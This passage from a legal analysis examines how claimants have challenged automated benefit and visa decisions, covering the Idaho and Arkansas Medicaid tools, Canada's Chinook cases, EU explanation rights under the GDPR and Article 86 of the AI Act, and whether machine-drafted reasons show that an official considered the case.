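The disclosures showed that the tool was poor. The state could use only 733 of the 3,512 participants' records it started with to build the formula, and its own staff estimated that 10–15% of participants might get too little. Before the state abolished human review of budgets, 62% of the budgets reviewed went up. People probably sought review when a figure looked wrong, so 62% can't be taken as the error rate for all participants, but the state had never checked how many budgets were too low. The state pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, but the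 court replied that "averages do not negate specifics".

Participants could not copy the 20-page booklet in which assessors scored their abilities, though they could look at particular questions and answers. Assessors copied the scores onto worksheets by hand and added them up, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Hearing officers still refused to make the state produce the booklet at appeals. The publisher said copying would cost it money and let people prepare their answers.

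The court found that the risk of error outweighed this harm, because nobody can prove a mistake in a document that is banned from the hearing. The state could protect the publisher by disclosing only the relevant pages under a confidentiality order. The court also told the state to do the following:

- write down what "health and safety" meant, since managers raised budgets on that ground and used their own judgement to apply it;
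- give reasons when it refused to raise a budget;
- secure a competent helper for each participant before confirming a cut, because almost 39% had no legal guardian or conservator;
- work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly.

Under this reasoning, the veteran with the knee claim would get the facts the tool had used, such as "no knee treatment in service records", and a chance to contradict them at a hearing. She would not need the source code. But the ruling came from a trial court and concerned cuts to existing benefits, so a court might require less for a new claim.

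After the plaintiffs won, the parties settled in 2016, but Idaho later turned to another assessment whose publisher also kept the manual private. In 2023 the court again ruled against the secrecy. Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023) reports that if the parties could not agree on a plan, they could give participants independent assessors with access to the manual, or the state could choose a tool without such restrictions. The ACLU of Idaho's summary, updated in November 2025, reports that the state still had no fair system and that the court had appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work.

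### Arkansas and the limits of winning

Arkansas claimants won on a different ground, inadequate public notice. Until 2016, nurses used their professional judgement to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person received. The state then adopted a formula called Resource Utilization Groups. The plaintiffs alleged that it cut their hours by 43% on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. In May 2018 a state court barred the formula because the public notice of the new rule had not described the nature and significance of the change, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*.

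The department responded with an emergency rule that used the same method. The trial court blocked the rule and held the department in contempt, but the state's Supreme Court found that the department had adopted it properly (Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019)). The state also could not simply go back to relying on nurses' judgment. Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* quotes a federal Medicaid official who wrote that the government "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". A successful challenge to an algorithm therefore does not necessarily restore an official's discretion.

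Individual disclosure can also reveal errors that public notice misses. The Center for Progressive Reform's *AI as ‘Arbitrary’ Intelligence* reports that the Arkansas algorithm reduced an amputee's care because the patient had no "foot problems". A person commenting on the proposed rule might not have anticipated this error, but the patient would have spotted it as soon as the state showed them the entry.

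*How Automated Benefits Determinations Violate Disabled People's Constitutional Due Process Rights* (2021), by the disability rights organisation DREDF, describes both of these legal routes and adds a third, the argument that cuts may break disability law by forcing people into institutions. Limits on suing a state can hinder any of the three. In *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, the Arkansas plaintiffs' side says that it avoided these limits by suing individual officials, and that the state settled for almost $500,000 and promised clearer notices and a better appeals process.

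Gillian Filyaw, a Nebraska woman, sued, arguing that the notice ending her Medicaid coverage was constitutionally inadequate. According to ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim*, a federal appeals court held in August 2025 that the state's immunity barred the suit because she had not alleged an ongoing violation. In *Filyaw v. Corsi* (2026), she petitioned the US Supreme Court to decide whether such a suit can go ahead. Under the appeals court's approach, a claimant may have a right to a proper explanation but no federal remedy once the agency has ended the benefit.

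Disclosure tends to accompany success for challengers. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) analysed 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions, many of them outside government. Among those with an outcome, challengers who obtained at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109, while those who obtained none won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that this difference almost certainly reflects which cases people bring. The coding adds to the problem, because challengers were counted as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and such challengers probably have stronger cases anyway.

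### Relevant considerations in common-law systems

English and Australian courts ask which considerations a statute requires, forbids or merely permits. If the statute does not mention a tool, an examiner may normally consult or ignore the tool's recommendation. She must still consider everything the statute requires, even if the tool left it out.

*Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), an Australian case that predates these tools, closely resembles the knee claim. A mining company had written to correct important facts about the location of a uranium deposit, but officials left the correction out of their summary for the minister, who decided without it. The Federal Court ruled against the minister, and the High Court of Australia dismissed his appeal. A minister may rely on a summary, but if it omits a material fact that he is bound to consider, he has legally failed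 to consider it. An examiner who reads only a machine's summary runs the same risk if the summary omits page 87.

English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, though statutes often do and fairness sometimes does. In *Doody* (1993), which concerned prisoners serving life sentences, the House of Lords held that people usually cannot make worthwhile representations without knowing the gist of the case they must answer. Telling the veteran only that "the tool recommended refusal" would hardly meet that standard, because she could not answer it without knowing which facts counted against her.

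### Canadian visa officers and Chinook

Canada's Federal Court has dealt with many challenges to Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that displays applicants' information to immigration officers and offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which officers can adapt. The immigration department says Chinook uses no AI to decide applications and does not recommend outcomes (Karas and Asadi, 2026, *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*). Even so, the cases show how courts respond when an applicant cannot see what the software contributed.

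In *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), an Iranian entrepreneur had sought a work permit to start an elevator installation business. The officer thought his revenue forecasts were speculative and refused the permit. Haghshenas argued that artificial intelligence had helped to produce the decision. Justice Henry Brown accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, but found that an officer had made the decision. He wrote that making the use of AI decisive "would elevate process over substance". The court had to decide whether the decision was reasonable on the record.

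That reasoning is sound if the record reveals the mistake, but less convincing if the software failed to show the officer something, because the officer's reasons may then look sensible. Later rulings made such a mistake harder to prove. According to Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made With AI*, the court held in *Pjetracaj* (2025) that the use of Chinook raises no issue of fairness or reasonableness without "clear evidence".

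The department holds most of that evidence but has not always kept it. In *Ocran* (2022), the court learned that the department did not retain Chinook's spreadsheets, but left open whether this made the record deficient (CILA's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the Use of Assisted Decision-Making Tools*). The applicants in *Mehrara* (2024) asked for the officer's working notes, the spreadsheet and any "risk indicators" that the software had shown. Justice Battista refused for three reasons, according to *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters. The notes recorded the officer's thoughts, while the court reviews reasons. Apart from the notes, the spreadsheet only rearranged information held elsewhere. The software had flagged no risk indicator in that case. But he warned that systematically deleting such material was not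 best practice and could cause the government trouble in future.

Applicants have done much better by challenging the reasons given for a decision. The Mehrara family won because the officer had not addressed their detailed evidence. In *Khosravi* (2023), the court set aside a refusal that ignored an applicant's study plan, and said that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool shows the officer only part of the application.

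The contrast is clearest in *Ilyas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2025). A Pakistani educator pointed out that three entries in his file had the same time, 4:47:48 pm, and argued that Chinook alone had made the decision. The judge found no evidence for this, but set the refusal aside because the officer had written only that the business purpose of the trip was "insufficiently substantiated", without saying why. Government lawyers suggested at the hearing that Ilyas had supplied no itinerary. The judge agreed that this might have been a valid reason if the officer had given it.

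Canadian law therefore protects applicants against bad reasons fairly well, whatever software the officer used, but it does little to help them find out what the software did. When Haghshenas complained that he had not received the officer's notes with his refusal, the court told him that he should have asked for them. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada has since made reasons easier to get by sending decision notes with refusal letters, according to its *Explaining application refusals* (2025).

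### The European right to an explanation

EU law comes closer to giving claimants a right to know about the tool itself. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check.

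The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her personal data into that result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. A description of every computing step would not be enough either. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the two sides' interests. National law could not rule out disclosure in advance for every trade secret.

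For the knee claim, such an explanation might read, "The system found no knee treatment in your service records. If it had, it would have recommended a grant." That would direct the veteran to page 87. The American bail judges who saw counterfactuals mistook them for facts about the defendant, so the agency would have to word the explanation carefully. But a claimant knows her own history and has a strong reason to look for the missing document.

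This right covers decisions that count as solely automated, and since SCHUFA these can include a score on which an official draws strongly. An agency could still argue that the right does not apply because its examiner made up her own mind. Article 86 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act partly closes this gap. It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, even if a human makes them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

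Article 86 does not expressly entitle anyone to see the recommendation or the data behind it. An agency might try to satisfy the article by writing, "The system suggested refusal, and an examiner reviewed the evidence", which would give the veteran nothing she could check. A court could reasonably find that this explanation is not "meaningful", and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would support that reading.

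Article 86's starting date is also uncertain. As adopted, the article was to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed to postpone a different chapter, but Article 86 depends on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system.

### Would minimum standards help?

Ascher and Lewis, of the legal policy group Governing for Impact, propose minimum standards for American agencies that use language models to make regulations rather than decide claims. They want to prevent rubber-stamping, and their main example is a plan by the US DOGE Service, a government cost-cutting team, that gave a person 12 minutes to review an AI-written proposal to repeal a rule. They argue that existing law already requires an agency to explain how it chose, prompted and checked the model, to deliberate and give its real reasons, and to make an independent human effort to consider public comments.

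The duty to explain the model would work well in adjudication if the agency explained each tool once instead of explaining it again for each claim. In Idaho, such an explanation would have shown from the start that the state had built its formula from about a fifth of the records. The duty to make an independent effort also has a clear counterpart in adjudication. Ascher and Lewis cite a federal appeals court's warning that officials who depend on "severely skewed staff summaries" may fail to consider comments properly. A summary that omits the only evidence in a veteran's favour is skewed in the same way.

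Time limits transfer less well from rulemaking to adjudication, because twelve minutes is far too short for a national regulation but might be ample for a claim with four pages of evidence. A claimant would also struggle to show that nobody deliberated, since courts rarely let her question the official. Ascher and Lewis acknowledge that their analysis is provisional, and they leave open how the standards apply when people do more of the work. Most agencies say they use these tools in that way.

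Caputo argues that AI could make government easier to scrutinise. Judges, legislators and the public could use it to search huge records, translate technical material and find the assumptions behind a decision. He would extend the administrative record with a "Model and System Dossier" that documents each tool's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their tools properly.

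The Center for Progressive Reform is more pessimistic. It warns, as Eric Posner did, that the reasons a model generates may not be the real ones. Judges might then be unable to say whether a decision was arbitrary.

How far each side is right depends on the technology. Idaho's formula assigned a dollar amount to each answer, so anyone who had the formula could change one answer and recalculate the budget, which nobody could do with an Arkansas nurse's judgement. In both states, officials and publishers kept the method from claimants, though the mathematics was not especially hard to follow. A language model's draft is much harder to trace, but an agency can still run the model again with page 87 included and see whether the draft changes. Stewart proposes giving affected people a similar right to test a system with altered facts, without being shown how it works inside.

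Caputo's proposal does not address errors in individual claims. A dossier might report that the tool misreads 5% of handwritten pages, but it would not show whether the tool had misread this veteran's pages. If a court deferred to the agency because the tool had passed its audit, it would be answering her specific complaint with the tool's average error rate, which the Idaho court refused to do.

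An agency therefore needs records of the individual case as well. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) draws on English administrative law to argue that a review should cover the whole process, including what people did before and after the software ran. It also warns that indiscriminate disclosure can hide important information. For the knee claim, a short log would be enough if it listed the software version, the pages the tool had read, its output, when the examiner saw that output and what she did next. The agency could produce the log automatically, and the veteran could see at once that page 87 was missing from the list of pages read.

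### Do machine-drafted reasons show that a person considered the case?

Courts use written reasons partly as evidence that someone thought about the case. In *Mehrara*, Justice Battista said that the presence or absence of analysis in the reasons is enough to establish whether an officer considered the relevant evidence. That inference was sensible when writing specific reasons took effort and required reading the file. But a language model could have produced a page in seconds about Ilyas's school in Pakistan, his finances and his missing itinerary, without any officer opening the application. The court that rejected one bare sentence might well have accepted that page.

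Mistakes in the text also do not reliably show whether a person or an AI wrote it. On November 3, 2026, the Federal Court sent back a decision that had stripped a man named Horvath of refugee status. The adjudicator had quoted a Federal Court ruling that "criminal harassment is a serious non-political crime", which was the point in dispute, but the court could find no such ruling. Language models are known to invent quotations, but Horvath's own lawyer blames carelessness and does not believe that the adjudicator used AI, according to *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026). The refugee board says that it directs its members not to use AI in their decisions. The court did not need to determine whether the adjudicator had used AI, because the quotation undermined the decision either way.

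Adjudicators have also long signed reasons that somebody else wrote. At the US Social Security Administration, staff writers draft many decisions for administrative law judges. This is defensible because the judge first decides the case and tells the writer why. A model can reverse that order by giving a result and reasons to an examiner who has not yet formed a view. Her signature then shows that she was willing to adopt the text, but not that she would have reached the same result by reading the file herself.

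An agency that wants better proof could have examiners record a provisional result and the main evidence for it before they open the draft, and could keep the draft alongside the final version. It could also log which pages examiners open. A court would learn more from a log showing that nobody had opened page 87 than from the wording of the refusal. Staff may reasonably object to such close monitoring, and some would learn to click through pages without reading them, so an agency might collect these logs for only a random sample of claims.

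Reasons also give the claimant something to challenge, and who wrote them matters less for that purpose. If a machine-written letter states that the veteran's service records mention no knee treatment, she can send the agency page 87.
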